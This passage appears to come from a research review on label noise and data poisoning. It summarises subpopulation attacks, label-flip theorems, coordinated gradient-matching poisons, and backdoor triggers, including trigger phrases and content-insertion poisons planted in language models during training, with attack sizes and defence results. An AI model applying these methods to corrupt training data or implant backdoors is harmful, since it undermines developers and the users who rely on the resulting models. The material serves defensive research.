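Sending the errors to one confusable option more than doubled the loss at 20% noise. Khan and Misri chose the rows to mislabel at random, so this noise was class-dependent. They identified the confusable options using the test data, which may have made that noise look more harmful. They did not try flipping each option to a fixed but unrelated one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of concentrating the errors on one label from that of choosing a confusable label. Each result comes from one training run.

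In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created label errors that depend on the input by degrading inputs with blur, fog, missing values and similar faults, then having a group of classifiers label them. A handwritten 4 with thickened strokes, for instance, might be labeled "9". Some popular training methods for noisy labels failed on these datasets but not on others with a similar amount of noise from unreliable labelers. Islam and colleagues conclude that the structure of the noise affects how hard it is to overcome.

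Structured errors are also harder to find after training. Li and colleagues developed a test that uses each training example's gradient and still detects many wrong labels after a network has memorized them. On CIFAR-100 with human labeling errors, it found 54% of the errors that confused unrelated classes but only 28% of those that confused classes from the same broad group. They did not test it on a cluster of similar images that shared a wrong label. The method compares each example with the average for its labeled class, and a large enough cluster would shift that average toward itself.

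There is less evidence from larger language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that flipping 40% of the labels did more damage than adding typing or grammatical errors to the text, but it did not compare scattered flips with concentrated ones.

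## Attacks on one subpopulation, and the effect of model size

An attacker who mislabels a cluster of similar examples can control a network's answers for that kind of input and barely change its overall accuracy. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) developed such an attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, in which the attacker tries to raise the error on a chosen subpopulation while leaving all other predictions unchanged. Unlike a targeted attack on one known input, a subpopulation attack has to work on group members the attacker has never seen. Target damage is the accuracy lost on test inputs from the group, and collateral damage is the accuracy lost on all others.

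Their attacker cannot see the training set or change its existing examples, but can add new ones and has a separate collection of similar data. To attack a group with m training examples, the attacker takes αm examples of the same kind from that collection, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. At α = 1, the group has as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

The attacker can choose the group in two ways. FeatureMatch uses annotations, such as the age and race of the people in photographs. In ClusterMatch, which needs no annotations, the attacker trains a network on the separate collection and uses the output of one of its layers to sort the examples into clusters, usually 100 of them. ClusterMatch was generally more effective. In a test on classifying faces by gender, with two poisons per clean example, it caused an average target damage of 33.5 percentage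 points in the five worst-hit groups, compared with 19.2 for FeatureMatch.

Attacks also did more damage when images were clustered by learned features than by pixels. On CIFAR-10, at α = 1, average damage to the five worst-hit groups was 32.7 points when clustering used a small network's last layer and 18.7 when it used pixels.

### Damage inside and outside the group

The table shows the average target damage to the five worst-hit ClusterMatch groups at α = 1. The poison counts are approximate.

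| Data | Less flexible model | Poisons | Damage | More flexible model | Poisons | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25,000 images | Small convolutional network | 121 | 32.7 | VGG-16, all layers trained | 181 | 61.6 |
| Faces, 7,000 images | VGG-16, last layer trained | 48 | 13.2 | VGG-16, all layers trained | 38 | 38.5 |
| Film reviews, 12,500 texts | BERT, last part trained | 171 | 2.9 | BERT, all layers trained | 136 | 12.9 |

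Poison fractions of about 0.5 to 1.4% were therefore enough to seriously harm performance on some groups, and the harm was greater for the more flexible model in all three comparisons. In two of them, however, both models were the same network and differed in how much of it training could change rather than in size.

These are also the worst results among many groups, so chance probably inflated them. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that repeated runs of one label-flip attack on a group of MNIST digits gave widely varying error rates, even with the same starting weights and batch size.

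The damage was less local than these figures suggest. With the fully trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked groups made up about 0.7% of the data, so a loss of 61.6 points within a group lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Accuracy on all other images fell by 1.3 points, so about three times as many new errors fell outside the group as inside it. On the faces, accuracy outside the group fell by 2.9 points. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of these drops, but the results do not show that the fit stayed strictly local.

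### Why filters struggle

Jagielski and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can defend certain learners. Suppose a learner chooses a label for each group using only the training labels in that group. An attacker can copy every example in the smallest group and give each copy the opposite label. The training set then contains two equally large versions of the group with opposite labels, and nothing in the data shows which is correct.

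With n examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples, so the attack needs at most n/k poisons. The copies produce an exact tie, and one more poison would break it. The attack can need far fewer poisons when groups differ in size. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the smallest with a frequency of 1%, the general limit is 200 poisons, but 20 will almost always be enough.

Real networks do not fully meet the theorem's assumption. Even with two poisons per clean example, no group's accuracy fell to zero. The argument also covers only defenses that rely on the training data alone. A developer with a diverse, carefully checked validation set could notice a drop in one group's accuracy, but would need to know which groups to check.

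Tests of existing filters gave mixed results. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples with the highest loss. Even with the exact number of poisons as input, it worked on only some groups of faces. It reduced target damage from 48 points to about zero in one group, but damage rose from 24 to 26 points in another. Such a filter can backfire when poisons outnumber the clean examples in a group. In a synthetic example with 30 poisons and 20 clean examples, the model learned the wrong label, so the clean examples had the highest loss and TRIM removed them instead of the poisons.

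### Flipping just over half of a group

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who flip existing labels instead of adding examples. In the paper, a learner is δ-local if its distribution of predictions for any training input differs by at most δ from its distribution over the input's whole group. At δ = 0, the learner treats all members of a group alike. If it also minimizes training errors, it must give each group that group's majority label. This is the local vote described earlier, with the group as the neighborhood.

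Let γᵢ be the frequency of group i and n the number of training examples. For two classes and δ = 0, their theorem says that a label-flip attack of size

2γᵢn

makes the learner misclassify the group with probability at least 1 − exp(−9γᵢn/5).

This count is larger than the group's average size, γᵢn, because the proof in the paper's appendix allows for the group's size to vary from one random training set to another. The attacker needs to flip just over half of the group's labels. With the stated probability, the group has at most 4γᵢn examples, and half of that is 2γᵢn. The theorem's upper limit is therefore well above the number of flips usually needed. If a group has m examples, all correctly labeled, the attacker needs only ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 flips, where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down.

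For a group of 250 images in a training set of 50,000, the theorem's limit is 500 flips, twice the size of the group. But 126 flips, a poison fraction of about 0.25%, are enough, because they leave 126 wrong labels against 124 correct ones. If the group is equally common in the test data and the other predictions do not change, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, or 50 errors on 10,000 test images. An attacker who could only add examples would need 251 to outnumber the group.

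### Experiments by model size

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on groups defined by annotations. They flipped half of a group's labels (α = 1) or two-thirds of them (α = 2), and in some tests on faces they flipped 80%. The last two columns show how much higher the average target damage was in the largest model than in the smallest.

| Dataset and task | Training examples | Models | Half flipped | Two-thirds flipped |
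|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: predict income from census data | 32,561 | Logistic regression and small networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | 269,037 | Four BERT models, from BERT Tiny to DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA: predict gender from photographs | 162,770 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

The larger models' higher starting accuracy may explain part of their greater loss, but not all of it. With two-thirds of the labels flipped, DistilBERT was less accurate than the smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups of comments, and the largest model was also the less accurate one on 6 of 8 groups of faces.

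Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On one such group, the 314 nontoxic comments that mention Buddhists, the attack lowered BERT Tiny's accuracy by 2 points and BERT Medium's by 82. For the largest groups, the difference between models was only 2 points on the comments and 1 point on the faces, because there were enough poisons to change even the smaller models' predictions.

The smallest groups were hard to poison in every model, with average damage of 4 points on the comments and 9 on the faces. This conflicts with the idea that predictions for each group follow the majority of its labels, since flipping two-thirds of the labels should then change the predictions for a group of any size. A likely explanation is that examples that share an annotation are not necessarily close together in the network's features. A few dozen flipped labels may therefore behave like isolated poisons,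 which the network memorizes one at a time.

Model size does not appear in the theorem. Gupta and colleagues infer from earlier research on memorization that larger models are more local (have a smaller δ), but they did not measure δ in the models they attacked. The experiments support a link between size and vulnerability but do not show that locality causes it.

### Why some groups are easier to attack

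Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied linear SVMs, whose geometry is easier to see. They measured how many poisons, relative to the number of clean examples, an attacker must add to make the model misclassify half of a group. The attacker could choose each poison's features as well as its label. They tested 12,317 groups in two-dimensional synthetic data and 2,736 in the Adult data.

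Where the classes overlapped, most groups were easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group shown required poisons equal to 3.5% of the clean data. Where the classes were well separated, the groups differed much more. In one dataset, the poisons required ranged from about 5% to 36% of the clean data.

The best predictor of difficulty was how much a model's loss on the clean data must rise for it to misclassify the group. To estimate this, Rose and colleagues looked for the model with the lowest loss on the clean data among those that misclassify at least half of the group, then subtracted the loss of the normally trained model. If the difference is small, the boundary can move past the group without greatly increasing the loss on other clean examples. A group surrounded by examples of its own class is harder to attack, because a straight boundary cannot reach it without misclassifying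 many of them.

Individually, a group's size and the model's accuracy and loss on it did not predict well how hard the group was to attack. Descriptions of the people in a group were also unreliable predictors. In the Adult data, two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in whether the census recorded them as "unmarried" or "not in family", yet the attack needed about 310 poisoned examples for the first and 1,100 for the second.

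If a learner followed each group's majority, the difficulty of attacking a group would depend mainly on its size. For linear models it did not, which shows how far they are from fitting each group separately. A flexible network can bend its boundary around a group and misclassify it with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere, which would make many more groups easy to attack. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with 25 clusters of points in two dimensions. When they poisoned one cluster, logistic regression hardly moved its boundary, because correctly labeled clusters nearby held it in place. A network with two layers of 300 neurons bent its boundary to follow the poisoned points.

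### Resistance to noise and vulnerability to group attacks

Large networks can therefore resist scattered wrong labels better than small models and still be easier to attack through one group. A flexible model follows the labels near each input, which protects it only while most of those labels are correct. Once an attacker has mislabeled most of a group, a rigid model does better because it cannot fit the group separately from the rest of the data.

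Studies of scattered noise usually report accuracy on all test data, while studies of group attacks report accuracy on the group. In the example with 250 images, a network could misclassify the whole group and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. A linear model might classify that group correctly but lose 20 points to the extreme, optimized poisons that Koh and colleagues used. Which model is safer depends on what the attacker can do and whether the developer cares more about average accuracy or accuracy on the worst-served group.

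Even for scattered noise, large networks are less resistant once they have fitted all the wrong labels, as Mallinar and colleagues found.

### When extra parameters help the attacker everywhere

An attacker who can design the inputs as well as the labels may benefit from a larger model without targeting a particular group. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves this for linear and logistic regression, even when training includes a defense against extreme examples. One such defense, the clipped mean, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length before averaging. Another replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

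Let D be the number of parameters, H the number of honest examples and P the number of poisons. If

D ≥ 169H²/P²,

then for any model the attacker wants, there is very probably a set of P poisons that makes it a stationary point, where training would stop. The theorem does not show that training would reach that point from an ordinary start.

The proof relies on random directions in a high-dimensional space being nearly perpendicular, so the gradients of honest examples mostly cancel. If each gradient is scaled to length 1, their average has a length of at most 12/√D, so H honest examples together push the model with a strength of about 12H/√D. Allowing for random variation raises the 12 to 13. The poisons can act together and withstand a push of up to P, so the attack succeeds if P ≥ 13H/√D, the same condition as above.

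With one poison per 100 honest examples, the condition requires about 1.7 million parameters. But the theorem also assumes that H is at least 6,272 × D × ln D, or about 150 billion honest examples in this case. The theorem therefore covers only models with far more data than parameters. Hoang outlines a version for overparameterized models, in which the number of poisons needed grows roughly with the square root of H. Both versions assume that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true of real images and texts.

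In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, adding parameters first reduced the error and then increased it, even with at most one poison per 100 honest examples. With more poisons, the best model was smaller. However, the attacker in these tests supplied harmful gradients at each training step, which is a stronger attack than supplying fixed examples.

Hoang estimates that label flips are weaker than designed poisons by a factor of √D, where D is the number of parameters, or 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. The estimate is rough and unproven, but it helps explain why large models can tolerate flipped labels and still be vulnerable to designed inputs. It does not apply to every attack that controls only labels. In linear regression, where a label can be any number, Hoang's attack on the geometric median uses random inputs and chooses only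 their labels. For neural networks, Hoang argues only informally and expects any such effect to require more parameters.

### Later tests on language models

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of model size across 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisons. The poisons all came from one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their answers mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a country. The task plays the role of the subpopulation, although the attack inserts content instead of flipping labels.

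On the poem task, the attacker's content appeared in an average of 38.8% of answers. With the most effective type of poison for each model, the figure exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models. On other tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5% of answers. The models did more than memorize the ten poisons. When the poisons mentioned seven different years, the models' answers mentioned an average of 39. None of the ordinary examples came from the target task, so there were no clean examples of that task to offset the poisons.

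After Sun and colleagues controlled for other factors, the correlation between model size and attack success across all three tasks was only 0.05 and not statistically significant. The results within single model families are less clear. On the poem task, average success in the Qwen-2 family rose from 30% at 3 billion parameters to 52% at 14 billion, then fell to 48% at 32 billion. In the Gemma-2 family, it was 38% at 2 billion and 36% at 9 billion.

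Results on hidden triggers are also mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite experiments in which larger language models were generally more vulnerable, with Gemma-2 as an exception. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a trigger in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the training method made a much larger difference than model size. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but 4.7% of the time when training could change the whole model. Jagielski and colleagues found the reverse when they compared partly and fully trained networks. Sun and colleagues suggest that full training dilutes the poisons' effect, but they used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, which could account for some or all of the difference.

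## Poisons that act together across the dataset

Clustered label flips, including those that take over a single group, work by outnumbering the correct labels in one part of the feature space. Scattered poisons can also work together, because all training examples change the same weights. An attacker can design them jointly so that their small effects on those weights add up. This threatens the buffer argument's fourth claim, that poisons do not reinforce one another. An attacker can also give every poison the same distinctive feature, so that the network learns one rule instead of many separate exceptions.

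### Where training can come to rest

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss and stops making progress where the average gradient is zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which bad weights an attacker can turn into such a resting point. Let w be a set of weights with poor test accuracy, g_clean(w) the average gradient over the clean examples, g_poison(w) the average over the poisons, and ε the number of poisons per clean example. Training can come to rest at w only if

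g_clean(w) + ε × g_poison(w) = 0.

At bad weights w, the gradients of the clean examples usually move training toward better weights, and the gradients of the poisons must cancel that effect exactly. Only the poisons' average gradient matters, so they can lie anywhere in the input space. Exact cancellation does not guarantee that training will reach w from an ordinary initialization.

The number of poisons needed depends on how much each one can influence the model. In linear regression with unrestricted inputs and labels, this influence has no limit, so even a tiny share of poisons can be enough. In classification, the usual loss limits the influence because it falls very little when the model improves on an example it already fits.

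Two-class logistic regression shows how this works. Let t = y(w·x) be an example's score in favor of its training label y, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the probability that the model gives to that label. The example then pulls toward larger weights with a strength of

t(1 − p),

where a negative value means a pull toward smaller weights.

| Probability of the training label | Pull toward larger weights |
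|---|---|
| 20% | −1.11 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 78% | 0.278 (the maximum) |
| 95% | 0.147 |
| 99% | 0.046 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 |

Clean examples that the model confidently misclassifies pull hard toward smaller weights. To balance them, the poisons must pull toward larger weights, and none can do so with a strength above 0.278. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ τ = −(average of t(1 − p) over the clean examples) / 0.278,

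with τ set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. Below this threshold, no set of poisons can make w a resting point.

For example, suppose w misclassifies 10% of the clean examples and every score is either +5 or −5. The clean average is −0.467, so the attacker needs about 1.7 poisons per clean example. Shrinking the weights until every score is +2 or −2 doesn't change the predictions, but it reduces τ to zero. A model that makes the same mistakes with less confidence is therefore an easier target. Lu and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by halving their target weights. For logistic regression, τ fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the drop in accuracy from 3% poisons grew from 23 to 44 percentage points.

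### Does memorization work against the attacker?

A poison that the network has already memorized exerts little pull on the weights, so it should do little to hold them at a bad setting. In the table, about 40 poisons fitted with 99.9% probability pull only as hard as one fitted with 78%. Lu and colleagues also consider the extreme case of a loss that is zero for every correctly classified example. A linear classifier trained with this loss cannot settle at weights that misclassify a clean training example, even if nearly all the training data are poisons.

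But in this extreme case, the clean pull is also zero if the weights classify every clean training example correctly, so the poisons have nothing to cancel. Many settings of an overparameterized network's weights achieve this, and they can make very different predictions on new inputs. Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST networks, for instance, lost test accuracy as they memorized wrong labels. The argument from fading pull therefore applies to predictions on the clean training examples, whereas the buffer argument is about predictions on new inputs. A poison may also do damage before the network fits it, by changing features that other predictions depend on.

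The threshold is less informative for deep networks than for linear classifiers, because for a network it is necessary but not sufficient and accounts for only the last layer. With ten classes, the maximum pull is about 1.10 instead of 0.278, so the proven threshold is about a quarter of the two-class value. Lu and colleagues report the two-class value because it predicted their results better. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the two-class value is 0.98 poisons per clean example, while the proven minimum is about 0.25.

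Poisoning below τ can still do harm, because τ applies to one particular set of weights. An attacker with fewer poisons may still steer training to other weights that are nearly as bad. For logistic regression on MNIST, the target weights had a τ of 1.15 and would have lowered accuracy by 71 points. With only 0.1 poisons per clean example, the attack did not reach those weights but still lowered accuracy by 64 points.

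### How much accuracy coordinated poisons remove

In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained a separate network to generate all the poisons together to raise the victim's loss on validation data. Their 2023 attack starts from bad target weights and adjusts the poisons jointly until the gradients nearly cancel at those weights. Both attacks alter images but keep their original labels, so the damage does not come from label flips. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after retraining from scratch. The percentages in the headings give the number of poisons relative to the number of clean examples, so at 100% the poisons make up half of the training set.

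| Model and dataset | Label flips, 3% | 2022 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 10% | 2023 attack, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
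| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | – | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

On ResNet-18, the 2023 attack did about 86 times as much damage as the same number of label flips. A vote among neighbors in a fixed feature space can't explain this much damage, because adding 3% poisons to such a vote could lower accuracy by at most about 3 points. The coordinated poisons must have changed something that many predictions share, such as the network's features or the general position of its decision boundary.

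Label flips had little effect even in very large numbers. Lu and colleagues found that when there were as many flipped examples as clean ones, the accuracy of the two MNIST networks fell by only 0.10 and 0.07 points. This is surprisingly little, because half the labels were wrong, which is exactly Oyen and colleagues' tipping point when each class has one possible wrong label. The same number of coordinated poisons lowered the two networks' accuracy by 12 and 24 points.

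Joint design also seems to matter. An older method that builds its poisons one at a time lowered the accuracy of the MNIST networks by only 0.37 and 0.09 points at 3%, compared with 1.50 and 1.11 for the 2022 attack. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of coordination.

Large networks' advantage over linear models shrinks when the poisons are coordinated. On MNIST, label flips reduced logistic regression's accuracy by about 150 times as much as the convolutional network's, but the 2022 attack reduced it by only 2.5 times as much. The gap appears larger in the 2023 results because Lu and colleagues gave logistic regression a much worse target. Its target weights by themselves would have lowered accuracy by 71 points, compared with 20 to 25 for the networks. With 3% poisons, the attack achieved 32% of the target's damage in logistic regression, 39% in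 the convolutional network and 63% in ResNet-18. These figures are not evidence that deeper networks resist coordinated poisons better.

The largest losses also depend on generous assumptions about the attacker. Some of the poisons in the 2023 attack had pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When the researchers clipped them to that range, the losses at 3% fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional network. Both attacks assume that the attacker has the clean training data and knows the model's design and training procedure. In the 2022 tests, the convolutional network lost 0.62 points instead of 1.11 when the poisons were made for the three-layer network, and 0.27 when they were made for logistic regression.

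Defenses helped only partly. A filter called Sever, which removes examples with unusual gradients, reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 5.9 to 4.4 points when the poisons had valid pixel values. Another defense splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote of their predictions, so that each poison can affect only one model. With 0.8% poisons and 1,200 parts, it reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8 to 1.7 points. But it also lowered accuracy when training on clean data from 99.1% to 95.5%, a larger drop than the 1.1 points it saved under poisoning.

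### Attackers who can see training

An attacker who can replace the poisons during training doesn't need to keep the network from memorizing them. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the current weights and adds new poisons at every step. Each poison is an image whose gradient imitates a harmful change to the weights. On CIFAR-10, poisons making up as little as 1% of the data reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing.

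This attacker is much stronger than one who posts files online and waits for a developer to collect them. Such an attack could arise when many participants contribute data during training. Bouaziz and colleagues note that earlier poisoning attacks, which fixed their poisons in advance, had only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks. Their result fits the gradient-balance account, since a fresh poison's gradient is still at full strength.

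In a later test on MNIST, *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) also used poisons built from chosen gradients. The poisons caused substantial losses of accuracy that lasted for five passes over the data, although the attacker controlled neither the weights nor the order of the examples. Five passes are too few to show whether the network would have recovered with longer training.

Poisons can also act together to change a model's prediction on a single input. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to make a ResNet-18 assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes. The poisons were slightly altered images with correct labels and made up 1% of the training set. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. For 59% of the combinations of photograph and wrong class, the attack succeeded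 in all eight training runs, while for 17% it succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

Photographs that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. Xu and colleagues also found that the threshold τ, which is calculated without running an attack, helps predict which wrong class is easiest to induce for a given image. So even at a fixed poison fraction, the stability of the clean model's prediction affects how easily coordinated poisons can change it.

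### One mark, one rule

In a backdoor attack, the poisons can come from any part of the data as long as they share a mark. Suppose a linear classifier uses three features, and the third is zero in all clean data. The clean examples determine the first two weights but leave the third free. An attacker adds varied examples in which the third feature is 1 and the label is −1. If the first two features always contribute a score between −5 and 5, a third weight of −6 gives every marked input a negative score without changing the score of any clean input. The classifier fits all the poisons with this one weight, which also causes it to misclassify new marked inputs.

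Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that spare capacity of this kind is what makes backdoors possible. Let H be the set of classifiers that a model can represent, h\* the correct classifier and D the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁ to X_k with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁ to b_k, H contains a classifier h such that

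h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and

Pr(h(x) = h\*(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D.

The model can therefore give any labels to the k sets and still classify ordinary inputs correctly. This requires more than the ability to fit random labels, which Zhang and colleagues tested, because predictions on ordinary inputs must also stay correct.

Their main theorem concerns sets that an attacker can produce by adding a permitted mark to inputs of one class. A backdoor is possible if the memorization capacity for these sets is at least 1, and impossible if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The number of poisons needed is on the order of

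(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv,

where ε_adv is the share of marked inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC(H) is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear, so the poison fraction can be arbitrarily small if the training set is large enough. The theorem assumes that the learner finds a classifier with no training errors, and does not describe how gradient descent would get there.

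Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity for several simple models. A linear classifier with d features has a capacity of at least d − s if its clean inputs occupy only s dimensions. With enough unused dimensions, even a mark in a random direction usually works. A linear classifier has zero capacity if the clean inputs fill the whole region where inputs can lie.

A more flexible model can have spare capacity even then. Consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with correct labels that change s times along the line, and a model that allows up to d changes. Its spare capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because the model needs only two extra changes to give a single point the wrong label and return to the correct label immediately afterward. These two changes form the narrow spike of the buffer argument, so harmless memorization of an isolated poison and the backdoor both use capacity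 that the correct classifier leaves free.

The same paper's experiment tests detection, not the capacity theorem. Manoj and Blum added varying shares of backdoor poisons to MNIST and used adversarial training. The loss on altered training images rose with the share of poisons. When that loss was low, the network also resisted the backdoor and other small changes on test images. A developer could therefore treat a high loss as a possible sign of poisons, although the supporting theory assumes that the developer knows which kinds of marks an attacker might use.

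Poisons scattered across the dataset cluster together in the network's features when they share a mark, even if they have little else in common. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisons, all labeled as one target class. In the features just before the last layer, each of the other nine classes' unmarked images had an average 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average. Adding the mark reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

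The buffer argument correctly predicts that accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high, but not that the network also gives the wrong label to many kinds of new inputs that carry the mark. Both results occur because the mark is absent from clean data, so no clean example contradicts the rule linking it to the wrong label, and ordinary test inputs don't trigger that rule. An attacker could lower ordinary accuracy by choosing a feature that is common in ordinary inputs, but the poisons would then have to overcome all the correctly labeled examples with that feature.

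The number of marked poisons can matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier figure of 250 malicious documents, which made language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents did not. The attack with 250 documents worked about equally well at every model size, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

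### Reducing the capacity to fit poisons

If backdoors depend on spare capacity, reducing that capacity should weaken them. Granziol derives a formula for kernel ridge regression, in which a penalty of strength λ keeps the model from fitting its n training labels exactly. Suppose m poisons lie at nearly the same point in feature space, share a label y (+1 or −1), and have a similarity of about 1 to a marked test input. If the clean examples have a negligible effect there, the poisons change the prediction by

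y × m / (nλ + m).

With nλ = 10, ten poisons produce half of the maximum change and 90 produce nine-tenths of it. Without the penalty (λ = 0), one poison produces the maximum change. If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the effect depends on the poison fraction m/n, unlike in Manoj and Blum's theorem, where the learner fits every training label.

For networks, Granziol penalized how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. In kernel regression, this penalty provably reduces the model's capacity to fit its training data. The table shows results for image classifiers trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, 2% of them poisoned.

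| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the stronger penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Longer training restored about four of those points and most of the backdoor's success. The network seems to have needed much of the same flexibility to classify ordinary images well and to learn the attacker's rule, as the capacity theory would predict. But the penalty also makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, including the mark, so these results do not isolate the effect of capacity.
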